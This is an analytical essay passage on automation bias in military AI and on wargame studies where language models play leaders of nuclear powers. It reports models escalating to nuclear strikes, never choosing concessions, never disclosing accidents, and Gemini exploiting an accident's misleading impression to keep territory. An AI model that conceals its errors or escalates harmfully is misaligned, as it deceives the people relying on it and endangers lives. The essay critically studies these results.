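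The aircraft experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they overlook a problem because the software raises no alarm. The second error is closer to what reportedly happened before the Minab school strike, when some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both errors in an experiment published in 1999, which Horowitz cites. On a monitoring task, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its recommendations even when their training and the other instruments contradicted them.

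In the 9,000-person survey, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI were prone to overconfidence in it, which suggests that knowledge helps. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. Neither group resembles a cabinet, and a head of government may well know less about AI than a second-year cadet.

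### Whether trust has time to settle

Horowitz expects attitudes to a new technology to pass through three stages: early hype, a later "trust gap", and what he calls calibration, when experience brings expectations into line with performance. Automation bias is most likely during the hype.

His example of a trust gap is from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loaders to breech-loading and repeating rifles, which were already mature when the war began. This preference probably made their army less effective. An army in the first stage might trust its software too much and act on a false missile warning. In the second stage, it might ignore software that could have exposed the warning as false.

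Horowitz calls the model notional. Some products, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a cycle of hype and disappointment. Early accidents can also turn an organisation against a technology altogether. He even thinks that having slightly too little trust in a system that detects missile attacks might be useful, to guard against automation bias.

Frequent updates could prevent calibration, although this is an inference from his model that none of these experiments tested. Suppose an intelligence officer receives ten identifications a day from a system that is wrong 10% of the time, but learns the truth about only one in 20. After a month the officer has 15 results, with a one-in-five chance that none is a mistake. After 18 months the officer has 270 results, including about 27 mistakes, and a fairly good idea of the error rate. If the Pentagon replaces the model every month, the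 officer may never have many more than 15 results for any one version.

Some of what the officer has learned remains useful after an update, however. The cadets resisted bad advice from a system they had never used, so their advantage did not come from experience with a particular version. If it came from training, that training should still help when the version changes. Horowitz also suggests that rapid progress could make accidents less likely and help operators gain confidence sooner.

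But better software can make its users less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts a system's error rate from 10% to 2%, and its users, who once caught half the errors, now catch none. Uncaught errors still fall from 5% to 2%, so the update is worth having. But if an enemy found a way to fool the new version, users would miss many more errors because they no longer check.

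A rival government has even less evidence than the officer. It doesn't receive the 15 checked results, so its trust or distrust is based on little experience.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Other experiments have let language models make the decisions themselves. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

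*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises both studies and reports a longer game. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had the stronger nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

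Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see. A limited nuclear strike on a military target had a value of 450.

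| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won–lost, no deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Won–lost, with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Actions that matched announcements | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average error in forecasting the opponent | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |

The won–lost records leave out the games that models played against themselves. The percentages for nuclear escalation include these games and count each side separately, so each model has 14 appearances.

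In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint and lost to both other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 or higher in every game and won six of the eight. The deadline games used different scenarios, some of which threatened the player's state with destruction, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But GPT-5.2 also reached 450 or higher in a deadline scenario that was only a contest over mining rights, which suggests that the deadline mattered. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was too passive to be dangerous.

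GPT-5.2's opponents made the same mistake. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns when Gemini forecast that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. The forecast was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record, but that record came from earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

### How the 95% was counted

Payne reports that in 95% of games (20 out of 21), at least one side reached 450 or higher, which he describes as tactical nuclear use. The study became famous for this number, which AI Frontiers repeats in a common but less precise form, that language models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time.

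The category is broader than its name because two of the options above 450 are threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning before a strategic strike. However, Payne seems to mention only three occasions on which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if none of those led to use, states would still have used nuclear weapons in 17 of 21 games (81%).

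The count also includes accidents. At nuclear levels, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with an option one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised its choice from a lower option. Only Gemini chose all-out war, which it did once.

The models chose such actions in at most about 11% of their choices, not 95%. They made about 650 choices in all, and Payne lists 28 at 450 or higher before a game's final turn. If both sides had also gone that high on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70. The per-game figure is more relevant for judging the danger, though, because restraint on the other days of a crisis does little to offset a nuclear strike on one day.

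### What the rules and the prompts contributed

The game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A nuclear strike wore down both sides' forces, but the player faced no penalty for the consequences a real leader would fear most, such as millions of dead citizens.

The prompts also pushed the models in this direction. In one scenario, the models read that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In others, they read that backing down would make allies defect or encourage challenges around the world. The models never chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, not even a symbolic gesture. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make the models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to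 their reputation. The prompts offer a simpler explanation, since they described concessions in much the same way. But the wording can't explain everything, because models that read the same prompts behaved very differently.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) isolates the effect of particular phrases in a simpler experiment. Chupilkin wrote five scenarios modelled on recent wars and varied seven facts in each, such as expected casualties and domestic support. The seven facts combine to make 128 versions of each scenario, or 640 in all. He ran each version 100 times on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

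The average was about 35. Raising the stated chance of a quick victory from 30% or less to 70% or more added 23 points, and strong domestic support added 26. High casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each had a much smaller effect. A window of opportunity that was about to close, the usual motive for preventive war, made little difference in most scenarios. In every one of Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, however, the models produced arguments for acting before the window closed.

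The effect of the stated chance of victory matters most for miscalculation. If a general staff overrates its drones and tells the model that victory is 70% likely, the model cannot independently discover that the true figure is 30%. Its recommendation will be based on the staff's error, but officers may take it as a second opinion. A model with access to test records and intelligence reports might do better, but Chupilkin's experiment gave the model only the summary.

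Chupilkin also tested four other models on the scenarios. Most gave the greatest weight to the same two facts, but their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, a higher chance of victory lowered the score. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came from the same company, yet a ministry that replaced one with the other would have received very different advice from the same briefing. These models are now old, as are the three in Payne's study. The scores are a poor guide to today's models, but they show how much advice can change when a ministry switches models.

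### Accidents that nobody admitted

The scoring rules matter less for Payne's result on inadvertent escalation. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, 46 times in all. Only the side that had the accident was told it was one. The prompts suggested that this side consider disclosing the accident, but no model did. In the examples Payne gives, opponents treated the accidents as signs of aggression or bad faith.

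Some models tried to exploit the confusion. Gemini, for example, wrote that an accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use this impression to keep the territory it had gained. This makes sense in a game where looking reckless helps a player win. A real government that had just fired a nuclear weapon by mistake would have a much stronger reason to explain itself at once.

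Still, governments may well stay silent after smaller accidents. If an uncrewed boat fires by mistake and the enemy pulls back, the government that owns the boat may prefer not to admit that it lost control. An agreement on autonomous incidents would give governments a channel for explaining such accidents, but only if they were willing to use it.

Two governments that relied on the same model might understand each other better. In the bargaining models, shared errors leave more room for a settlement. Payne's games give mixed evidence. When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Each model played itself only once, and the two games used different scenarios, so the results can't show whether the model or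 the scenario made the difference.

### Would a government ever do this?

AI Frontiers objects that such studies test an arrangement no government is likely to adopt. It argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or to follow its advice when they disagree. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for a system to make nuclear decisions. The US defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in such decisions.

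No state is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and Payne himself says that nobody proposes it, which is a good reason not to read his results as a forecast. But some states may still be tempted to automate. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by automated systems, because these reduce human control. That might appeal to a weak nuclear power that doubts whether its enemies believe its threats.

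The objection is weaker when a model only advises. A president who would never let a model choose may still read a list of options that a staff officer drafted with one. AI Frontiers itself notes that leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days and were dropped only later. If a model reliably leaves concessions off the first list, it could influence the outcome even if no one defers to it. But the list depends on the prompt, and an officer who asked for ways to end a crisis might get very different options from one who asked for ways to win it.

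Experiments with people also lack real stakes. The cadets earned a small course credit for finishing a survey that typically took 12 minutes, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Players in Schneider's wargame, who overrated a cyber weapon despite warnings about its uncertain effects, knew that nobody would die. Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players may lack much of that fear too, so a finding that models are more aggressive than experts in a game doesn't show how either would compare with a frightened president.

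An experiment closer to actual practice would give two rival teams of officers the same crisis and let some of them use a language model to prepare their estimates. The researchers could then compare the two teams' forecasts of the war. If the models brought the forecasts closer together, they would make a settlement easier, even if both forecasts were wrong. If each team's model repeated the assumptions in its own side's briefing, the teams could end up as far apart as before and more certain that they were right.
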